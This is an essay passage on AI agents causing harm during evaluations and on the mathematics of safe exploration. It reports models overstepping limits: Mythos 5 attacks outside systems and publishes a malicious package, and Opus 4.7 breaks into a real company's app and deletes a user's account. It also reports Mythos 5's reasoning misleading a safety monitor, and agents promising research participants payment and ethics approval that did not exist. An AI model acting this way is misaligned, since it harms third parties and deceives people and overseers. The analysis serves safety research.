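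Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labeled what it was seeing as real in only three of its actions, about 1%. The gap is wider than the research model's (31% against 66%), but the two are not directly comparable because the 31% comes from a stretch in which the research model was actively debating whether the systems were real.

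Anthropic then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same as before. When a line was added stating that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet, the model no longer used that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

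By Mythos 5's own account, the right choice depended on whether the internet was real, so unlike the agent in the seven-to-three urn bet, it had no good reason to ignore what it learned.

Once the model had started on a course of action, it was less likely to stop. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the model read this immediately before acting, it stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity came between the reminder and the action, and to 40% with three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model.

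Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's safety monitors, an AI system that checks transcripts afterwards for dangerous behavior. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

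### When a small chance of real harm is too much

During the replays, a researcher asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was a real outside system, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, the model replied that 5% had been "a lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1–2% or less.

Let p be the probability that the target is real, B the benefit of acting if it is simulated, and H the harm of acting if it is real. Attacking a stranger's machine brings no benefit, because the flag isn't there. Holding back is worth 0. The expected value of acting is then

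(1 − p) · B − p · H

This is positive only if H is less than B · (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.05, the limit is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so acting is worthwhile only if the harm is less than 19 times the benefit. Breaking into a company's systems surely does more than 19 times as much harm as solving one exercise does good, so the model should have stopped even by its own first estimate.

An agent could first check whether the target is real. Suppose the check correctly identifies every simulation but misclassifies a real target as a simulation with probability e. An agent that acts only when the check indicates a simulation does harm with probability p · e, and the limit becomes (1 − p)/(p · e).

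| Chance that the target is real | Limit on harm with no check | With a check that misses 75% of real targets | With a check that misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × benefit | 1.3 × | 20 × |
| 20% | 4 × | 5.3 × | 80 × |
| 5% | 19 × | 25 × | 380 × |
| 1% | 99 × | 132 × | 1,980 × |

The 75% column uses the research model's error rate in replays, which comes from one episode and is only a rough guide. A check with that error rate barely helps, raising the limit from 19 to about 25 at a 5% chance. A good check can be very valuable, but only if the agent can trust its own reading of the result.

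The table also shows that by lowering its estimate from 5% to 1%, Mythos 5 raised the amount of harm it could justify about fivefold. It had learned nothing new between the two estimates. This was fairly typical. When the model had admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

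Mythos 5 also argued that its next step, registering a throwaway account, was not the harmful one, and that it would abort if it met a genuine-looking identity check. This is a fair point about how to calculate H, which should be the harm that follows from the step being considered. But an intention to stop later counts only if the agent will actually stop. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to researchers' questions. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero.

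### Real, but off limits

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, confusing its fictional target with a real company that had nearly the same name. When it made no progress on the exercise, it found the company's application on the public internet. It attacked the company in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

When asked in replays whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time, but it also claimed to have authorization 75% of the time. It reasoned that the site must be part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. In only 1.5% of replays did it question in its reasoning who owned the site or whether it had permission. When researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

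Anthropic tested which kind of information would have made a difference:

| What researchers added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Made changes, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

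The model already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made little difference. It did not check whether it had permission, though the check could have been as simple as identifying who had given it. Its own estimates were reason enough to check. When researchers offered it three explanations for the site, it assigned an average probability of 25% to the site belonging to a real company with no connection to the exercise. At 25%, the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected harm only if the harm is less than three times the benefit.

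### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. On this view, the models had done what they were told under a false belief that Anthropic had given them. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It also says it relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed.

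The operational failure was real, and a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents. But that failure doesn't explain why Mythos 5 dismissed evidence, which its own copies could read correctly, or why it behaved similarly at AISI, where the internet was open by design. AISI also made mistakes, and some of its prompts wrongly led agents to think that no legitimate solution existed. But in other runs, agents had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly and still went out of bounds.

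Anthropic was investigating its own models, and its methods have limits. A model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the model, and its answers depend on how questions are worded. In replays, the responses from outside systems are invented, and the replays often begin after the model has started to misbehave. AI graders classified most of the outputs, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. The 5.5% rate of backing off is therefore less reliable than the finding that plain statements work better than hints. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak signs that Mythos 5 was less certain than it claimed, but these tools can produce false explanations.

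AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the original test in simulation and supports the finding of biased reasoning. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed the same problem, but less severely.

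The two organizations' replays seem to disagree about whether warnings help. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of its progress to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays of the same incident, a warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes before the attack began, cut the share of attacks from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted evidence that it was dealing with real people. The model may be harder to stop after it has started, which could explain the difference, since AISI's summaries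 described what it had already done. The wording may also matter, because Anthropic's warning mentioned harm as well as the fact that the people were real.

Outside scrutiny of Anthropic's incidents is still incomplete. METR agreed to investigate all four, and in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems and the right to publish on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR appears not to have published a report on these incidents by early December 2026. Its published work on Anthropic from this period covers other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a company document from August using that document alone, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration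 at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

### Newer models

Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, in which an AI system played the outside world and tried to provoke bad behavior. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Another set of tasks could not be completed without probing or breaking the boundary of the test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross that boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

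The improvement is uneven. In replays of the point where the research model began engaging its target's neighbors, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time.

Whenever the two newer models did serious harm in the simulated exercise, they had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This makes the results hard to interpret. A model that can recognize a simulation and behaves well only when it thinks its surroundings are real will look worse in a simulation than in the world, while one that behaves well because it suspects a test will look better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' improvement on the AISI incident.

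Models may learn to assume they are in a simulation during training, where many environments are simulated and the assumption is usually correct. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used this assumption to justify reckless or dishonest behavior. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". The behavior became rarer as training went on, but Anthropic has not found a definite root cause. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these environments. It considers it a fault for a model to conclude that "anything goes" because "this is simulated", even when the environment is simulated, since a model may not be able to tell whether it is in a simulation.

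## Exploration that cannot be undone

An agent that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to avoid mistakes, and much of the mathematics of learning by trial and error rests on a similar assumption. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies such learning, an agent repeatedly takes an action, sees what happens and receives a reward, a number it tries to make as large as possible over time. It does not know at the start which actions bring the most reward, so it has to try them. Researchers score it by its regret, the reward it missed compared with an agent that knew what to do from the start. An algorithm learns well if its average regret per step shrinks toward zero.

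Most proofs that an algorithm learns well assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some assume that the agent returns to its starting point after each attempt, as in chess. Others assume that it can always reach any state from any other, or that a single action can do only limited harm. If each mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1, an agent can make 1,000 mistakes in a million steps and have an average regret of at most 0.001.

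A trap is a state from which an agent cannot return to where it was. Suppose an agent enters one on its first step and then earns 0 on every step where it could have earned 1. Its average regret stays close to 1 however long it runs, and nothing it has learned helps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent can observe tells them apart. It can't run a small test, because the first try determines all its later rewards. However it chooses, even by tossing a coin, there is a possible version of the problem in which it has at least a 50% chance of getting low reward forever.

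Every method of safe exploration therefore needs an added assumption, such as that the agent knows something about safety in advance or can ask someone who does. Some researchers instead relax the scoring by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in Hell gets a perfect score by this standard because none of its actions there make any difference.

### Why a thorough explorer destroys itself

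Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this lenient standard dooms an agent that has to meet it everywhere. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current situation. The theorem covers agents that achieve this in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such worlds may contain traps or change their rules partway through.

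The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, that no course of action in the agent's actual world brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself by any means. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because even ordinary objects can be dangerous, and an advanced agent would have to lose a great many abilities before it had no way to destroy itself.

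The proof assumes that the agent is optimal in every computable world. Suppose the agent has jumped from a great height nine times to see whether it can fly and, despite endless further opportunities, will never jump a tenth time. Now imagine a second world that matches the real one exactly until the tenth jump and gives the maximum reward forever after it. The agent will never see anything that distinguishes the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. It therefore never gets the maximum reward in the second world and isn't optimal there. But the second world is computable if the real one is, so this contradicts the assumption. The agent must therefore make the tenth jump and, by the same argument, every later one. If each jump has at least a 1% chance of killing it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is at most about 0.7%, and this falls to zero as the jumps continue.

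The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has little more to gain and can stop exploring. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, one of the agents that meet the theorem's standard. The more Inq expects to learn from a course of action, the more likely it is to try it. Its exploration rule has no term for the harm an exploratory action might do.

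This theorem depends on the guarantee of success in every computable world. No deployed agent has such a guarantee, so the theorem does not imply that deployed agents will destroy themselves. It is still a good reason not to demand thoroughness for its own sake. The exploration reward described earlier, which gave agents credit only for actions they had carried out, is a mild version of that demand.

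An agent that simply maximizes expected utility can escape because it is free to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. Button 0 always pays 0.5. Button 1 pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that button 1 pays from the very first step and a 50% chance that it never will, and it values each step at 90% of the one before. Pressing only button 0 is worth 0.5 per step. Trying button 1 once at the start, and going back to button 0 if it pays nothing, is worth

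0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

The probe is therefore worthwhile. Suppose the agent presses button 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. It is then about 99% sure that button 1 will never give a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.455, so it never presses the button again. If button 1 starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent won't find out.

Missing a prize forever is better than falling into a trap, but Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that this kind of agent may avoid traps or head straight into them, depending on its starting beliefs. A deployed language model has no carefully chosen starting beliefs, and its estimates can shift without new evidence, as Mythos 5's did.

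### Committing or abstaining

An agent that can't judge how dangerous an action is may still be able to recognize an unfamiliar situation and do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study when this is enough. Their agent already has a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that works well in familiar situations. In each round, it sees a situation and either commits (follows the policy) or abstains. If it commits, it can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. If it abstains, it earns 0 and learns nothing about what committing would have done.

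A list of n numbers describes each situation. The most familiar situation sits at the origin, where every number is zero, and the distance from there measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing pays at the origin and that its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance. (Mathematicians call this second property Lipschitz continuity.)

Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once. In this setting, a single try made without looking at the situation can have infinite expected regret. Let the reward for committing be 1 minus the distance, so that L is 1. Suppose the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average distance is then 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, so the expected loss from committing blindly in the first round is infinite too. Liaw and Plaut prove this for any distribution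 of situations with an infinite average distance. The expected loss is still infinite if the agent waits a fixed number of rounds before committing blindly, or does so only with some fixed probability below 1.

No real accident causes an infinite loss, but the problem remains when losses are finite. If we cap the distance at 2^20, about a million, the careless try still loses 20 on average, while the agent can gain at most 1 per round. Yet the loss is 3 or less three times out of four, so an agent that had seen a few such tries would probably underestimate the danger.

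Caution also fails if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose the agent will face 1,000 situations, all at distance 1,000, and L is again 1. In one world, committing earns 1 everywhere. In another, it earns 1 minus the distance, or −999. Both worlds fit what the agent knows about the origin, and it can only find out which one it is in by committing. Never committing misses a total of 1,000 in the first world, while committing even once loses 999 in the second. If the number of rounds and the distance grow together, both losses grow in proportion, so the average regret never shrinks.

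Liaw and Plaut's algorithm is for the cases in between. For a run of T rounds, it draws a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T, the natural logarithm of T, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and keeps a running average of the rewards from committing in each one. It adds two margins to each average, one for chance and one for differences between situations in the same cube. If the total is below zero, committing there is almost certainly harmful on average, and the agent abstains in that cube from then on. Otherwise it commits. Committing by default is acceptable inside the region because the worst possible loss there is roughly L × ln T, or about 9L for 10,000 rounds.

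If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

The first term covers learning inside the region and the second covers opportunities missed outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret goes to zero, but this takes a very long time with many features. For 10,000 rounds, the algorithm divides the region into about 400 intervals with one feature and about 27,000 squares with two, which is more squares than rounds.

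The most important assumption is that similar situations have similar consequences. This is plausible for a robot arm moving a little faster than before, but much less so for an agent typing commands. Deleting a volume that only the staging system uses can look almost identical to an agent to deleting one that the live system shares, as it did at PocketOS. The agent also needs to know L, and doing nothing has to be safe. A self-driving car on a highway can't simply stop making decisions, and an agent halfway through moving a database may do more harm by stopping than by finishing. The agent must also actually use the option to abstain, which is why the penalty-free exit in Anthropic's replays mattered.

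### Expanding a safe region

Liaw and Plaut's trusted region stays the same size throughout a run, but they suggest that good results near its edge could justify enlarging it. An older method, SafeOpt, does something similar. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and tried it on movie recommendation and therapeutic electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. SafeOpt tries to find the best setting of a device when each test is expensive and some settings are dangerous. It starts from at least one setting already known to be safe, and it needs a limit L on how fast the score can change from one setting to the next.

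Suppose an engineer is tuning the speed of a robot arm. Each speed has a score that must not fall below 0, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of speed. The engineer knows that speed 3 is safe, and a test there gives a score of 4. The score therefore can't reach 0 before speed 3 + 4/2 = 5, so every speed from 3 to 5 is also safe. The engineer can now test speed 5 and repeat the calculation.

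| Speed tested | Score | Highest speed now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 + 4/2 = 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 + 3/2 = 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 1 | 6.5 + 1/2 = 7 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 7 + 0.4/2 = 7.2 |

The steps get smaller as the arm approaches the danger point, and if L is correct, no test crosses it. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) notes that with a single setting to tune, the safe values always form an interval, which might grow only at its ends. The full algorithm looks at the safe settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe region, and tests the one whose outcome is most uncertain, so it doesn't always test an end of the interval. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to robots that have to stay within several safety limits at once.

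If speeds above 9 were also safe and gave much better results, SafeOpt would not find them, because it would have to test the dangerous speeds in between. Its guarantee covers only the best setting it can reach safely. The guarantee also depends on L. An engineer who wrongly believed the score changed by at most 0.5 per unit would conclude from the first test that every speed up to 3 + 4/0.5 = 11 was safe, and might try 11 next.

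Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt applies its rule to a cautious estimate of the score. Calculating that estimate properly requires a limit on how complicated the unknown function can be, which users have almost no way of knowing. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported that, to their knowledge, every existing implementation had used a rule of thumb instead, which voids the safety guarantee. People had already used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robots and deep brain stimulation. Fiedler and colleagues propose a version that guarantees safety without that limit, though it still needs L.

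SafeOpt suits agents that adjust a continuous setting, such as a voltage or a dose, if an expert can supply a trustworthy L, the limit on how sharply outcomes change with the setting. It is of little use to an agent choosing between shell commands, because an agent can't test a command like deleting a database in small steps. The nearest equivalent is to try the command on one disposable file before running it on a thousand, which helps only if the disposable file is like the others.

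### Asking a mentor

After proving that agents that explore thoroughly come to harm, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploring to a mentor. The mentor is a trusted person or policy that Mentee can ask to choose in its place. Mentee keeps beliefs about how the world works and how the mentor behaves. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor take over for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward.

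Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. The second result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty. If it kept handing over at a steady rate, it would also have to keep learning at a steady rate, and it would run out of things to learn.

Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, some of which held rewards and others traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to its mentor on about 7% of steps. It outscored both the mentor and three other agents, including Inq, that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe if its mentor is safe, but it can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own, because it may wrongly believe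 that an action will earn a high reward.

To guarantee safety on those steps as well, an agent has to recognize when it doesn't know enough to act alone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. A small average risk is not good enough because it builds up over a long run, as the risk from single pings does over a sweep.

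Their first result, a negative one, is that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and makes the right action in each section independent of the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. In at least 9,000 sections it has never asked, so it can only guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe (taking L as 1), but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

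The agent can do much better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor did that. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. Learning the pattern keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. As the planned run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both go to zero.

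In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues show that essentially the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in worlds with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. But its bounds on regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is again the number of features that describe a situation. If we ignore constants, over a million steps the agent could ask questions on up to about 3% of steps with one feature and about 53% with ten. Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use, and suggest giving the agent past examples to start from so that it wouldn't have to learn everything by asking.

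As in the abstention model, the crucial assumption is that an action that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. They argue that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a better description of the spots would put the two far apart. This is a fair reply, but the agent then needs a description that already reflects where the dangers are. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem.

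The mentor also has to be available and competent. In Anthropic's cybersecurity runs, there was nobody to ask. Ash, the agent that wiped its own mail setup, did ask, but the person who answered had no authority over the account. Ash also asked for approval of its own plan, whereas the mentors in this research show the agent what they would do themselves. Cohen and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a mentor may never take some complicated and dangerous series of actions, even if the same person would fail to recognize the danger when asked to approve it. An owner who had never thought of resetting the account could have shown Ash how to delete one email without knowing what a reset would do.

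### Golden Handcuffs

The agent that Ebtekar and Cohen propose decides when to hand over to a mentor without measuring similarity. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that they could fall as low as −L, where L is now a large number rather than a rate of change. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little left to gain and much to lose, and these "golden handcuffs" keep it from trying anything new that might bring the terrible reward. If the expected value of its best plan drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the value recovers. Mentors also take over at random for short periods, less often as time passes, so that the agent can learn from them.

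Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that its rewards will be −L from now on. Since rewards are otherwise at most 1, its expected value is at most

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) · p

This falls to −1 when p reaches 2/(L + 1). A suspicion of about 2% is enough to bring in a mentor if L is 100, and about 0.2% if L is 1,000.

The suspicion comes from the agent's starting beliefs, which give some probability to every world a computer program can describe. For any event that hasn't happened yet, one of those worlds is identical to the real one until the event and then gives a reward of −L forever. The agent holds back because it might be in that world. The try-everything proof used the same kind of imaginary world with Heaven in place of Hell, so an agent had to keep experimenting in case a prize was waiting.

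From this, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that a short program can recognize unless a mentor has caused it first. The agent also matches or beats its best mentor on all but a shrinking fraction of steps. However, the L that the proof requires doubles with each extra bit in the program, so an event whose program is 20 bits longer needs an L about a million times as large. A larger L also makes the agent hand over more readily.

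The key assumption is this very broad set of starting beliefs, and no computer can calculate with it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate it well enough for a practical version, but nobody has tested one yet. (Other designs keep several models of the world separate and act only when all of them agree.) The handcuffs also block harmless novelty, so the agent may never achieve something that is beyond all of the mentors, even if it would be entirely good. The agent could also build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

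## Experiments that affect people

In the urn bet, the agent that paid to look also got the benefit, but when SafeOpt tunes spinal cord stimulation, a bad setting hurts the patient. When an agent experiments on people, some of them get the worse option so that others can have the better one later.

### Two reminder messages

Suppose a clinic's AI agent has to remind 1,000 patients to take one dose of a medicine and can choose between two messages. Patients miss the dose 10% of the time if they get message A and 14% of the time if they get message B. The agent doesn't know this and has no reason to favor either message. Sending everyone A would lead to 100 missed doses on average, and sending everyone B would lead to 140. If the agent tosses a coin to choose one message for everyone, it can expect 120 missed doses, 20 more than if it sent everyone A.

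It could instead send A to 200 patients and B to another 200, then send the other 600 whichever message did better. The 200 who get B will miss 200 × 0.04 = 8 extra doses on average. The agent may also pick the wrong winner. The gap between the two groups' rates has a standard deviation (a measure of how much chance moves it) of

√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.14 × 0.86/200) ≈ 0.032

With a true gap of 0.04, message B will look better about 11% of the time. When that happens, the remaining 600 patients miss 24 extra doses, which adds 0.11 × 24 ≈ 2.6 to the average. The total is about 11 extra missed doses, a little over half as many as with the coin toss.

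An agent can lower this further with adaptive allocation, which assigns more people to the leading option while the test is still running. Suppose it splits the first 200 patients evenly and then sends the leading message to 80% of the next 200. The worse message is ahead at the halfway point about 19% of the time, so the second half of the test leads to about 2.5 extra missed doses, compared with 4 under an even split. The final choice becomes slightly less reliable because fewer people have received the trailing message.

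| Plan | Extra missed doses in the test | Extra missed doses afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin, no test | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Test 400 evenly, then choose | 8 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Test 400 with a shift halfway | 6.5 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Split all 1,000 evenly | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The reduction in missed doses benefits patients who arrive later. The first 200 patients still miss 2 extra doses per 100 people, the next 200 about 1.3, and the last 600 about 0.5.

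Companies use adaptive allocation for much the same reason. Huang and Weinstein (2025), in *Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform*, complain that a fixed test keeps sending customers to the worse version until its planned end date. Adaptive methods can cause statistical errors that make the findings less trustworthy, but helping participants and getting reliable findings don't always conflict. *Adversarial bandits for drawing generalizable conclusions in non-adversarial experiments* reports that, in experiments on homework assignments, one family of algorithms largely avoided these errors and still gave students a small, reliable benefit.

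The totals in the table count every missed dose equally, regardless of which patient missed it. They don't show which patients missed doses, whether anyone asked for their consent, or whether missing a dose is a nuisance or an emergency for them. Adaptive allocation doesn't resolve these issues. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) argues that adaptive experiments still need informed consent and a favorable balance of risk and benefit for every option tested.

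### Systems that experiment on their users

Web companies have tested changes on their users for decades, usually with a person designing each test. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) drew attention to systems that automatically choose what to try and on whom. They considered this urgent because such systems were moving into services that many people depend on, including transportation and health care. They proposed judging the systems by three principles from medical research: protect people's autonomy, minimize the risk to them, and distribute that risk fairly.

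Bird and colleagues also warned that some of the usual safeguards are hard to apply to these systems. One likely reason is that consent forms and ethics reviews describe an experiment before it starts, but a learning system may not choose its next trial until a user arrives.

For example, a navigation app that always recommends the route it currently estimates to be fastest may never discover a better one, so it has to send some drivers another way. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) describe this in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* as a burden that future users impose on the current one, since the driver on the experimental route gains nothing from what the app learns.

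They also show that a minority of users can be worse off because an algorithm is also learning from the majority. In their example, a standard algorithm makes only a fixed amount of error on the minority if it serves them alone, but if it serves everyone, that error grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of users. In a variation on the example, the majority's data helps the minority instead, and no algorithm can do well in both cases. But if users differ enough, an algorithm that never experiments deliberately does nearly as well as any other, because ordinary use already supplies the information. An agent should check whether its users differ enough before it starts an experiment.

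*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, July 2026) reports an experiment on drivers in ten US cities. For six months, on alternating days, Google Maps steered trips away from about 100 congested stretches of road per city and onto routes with similar travel times. This changed the directions for under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by around 2% on the targeted stretches and around 0.35% across all affected roads. Engineers designed the experiment, so it was not autonomous in Bird and colleagues' sense, and it seems to have done more good than harm. But it sent extra traffic down quieter roads, and people who live on those roads may never have used the app. The announcement does not mention consent or ethics review.

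### Agents that run their own studies

AI Village is a public project in which several AI models each get a computer, internet access and a shared group chat. In 2025, its organizers asked the models to design, run and write up an experiment on people. According to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, the agents decided to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI, and planned a large in-person experiment although they had no bodies, premises or budget. After about 30 hours of work over two weeks, they had recruited 39 people for an online survey. They then discovered that they had left out the experimental condition, the difference in treatment whose effect they wanted to measure.

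According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a machine-written summary that may contain errors, the agents asked survey participants for the last digit of their birth year in order to sort them into groups, but never built the sorting. The 39 participants therefore gave their time to a survey that could not answer the research question. The only testers in the pilot were three of the models themselves, and none noticed that the sorting was missing.

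The false promises were more worrying than the bad design. The organizers stepped in because the agents' early plans promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval that the agents did not have. One model, GPT-5, drafted a survey that mentioned a payment and a review board that did not exist, though it never sent the survey to anyone. The agents may have copied the usual wording of research forms, but that wording would have misled participants who relied on it just as much.

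Other systems have run competent studies, but with much more human preparation. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that designed an experiment on visual memory and mental rotation, collected data from 288 people online, and wrote three papers. An ethics committee had already approved the tasks. The software could have launched the study by itself, but a person checked the settings and launched it, and two experimenters watched for messages from participants.

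In *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran nine experiments, each asking 40 people which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. An agent wrote each experiment, put it online, recruited participants through the platform Prolific, and waited 25 to 48 minutes for the data. Stanford's ethics board had approved the experiments under an existing protocol. The agent worked from a strict template, and the researchers' software added the consent form.

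The agents chose their questions by expected information gain, a measure of how much an answer would help them tell competing theories apart. The measure does not account for how a question affects the person answering it. This is fine for coin flips, but an agent studying grief might find that the most upsetting question was also the most informative. Prystawski and colleagues list less variety in theories, a flood of papers and a loss of training for scientists among the dangers of automated science. They do not list harm to participants, which is understandable for such a mild task.

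Automated psychology is moving quickly. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) report that their system produced a new theory of how people make decisions, and that its predictions held up in a study with new participants. Rehearsing studies on simulated participants first can spare people from badly made ones. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) describes a tool for this, which one research team has used to debug decision-making experiments before collecting data. Such a rehearsal could have exposed the missing condition in AI Village if someone had checked whether the simulated groups received different treatment. However, a rehearsal can't show how a real person will feel about a question.

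### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

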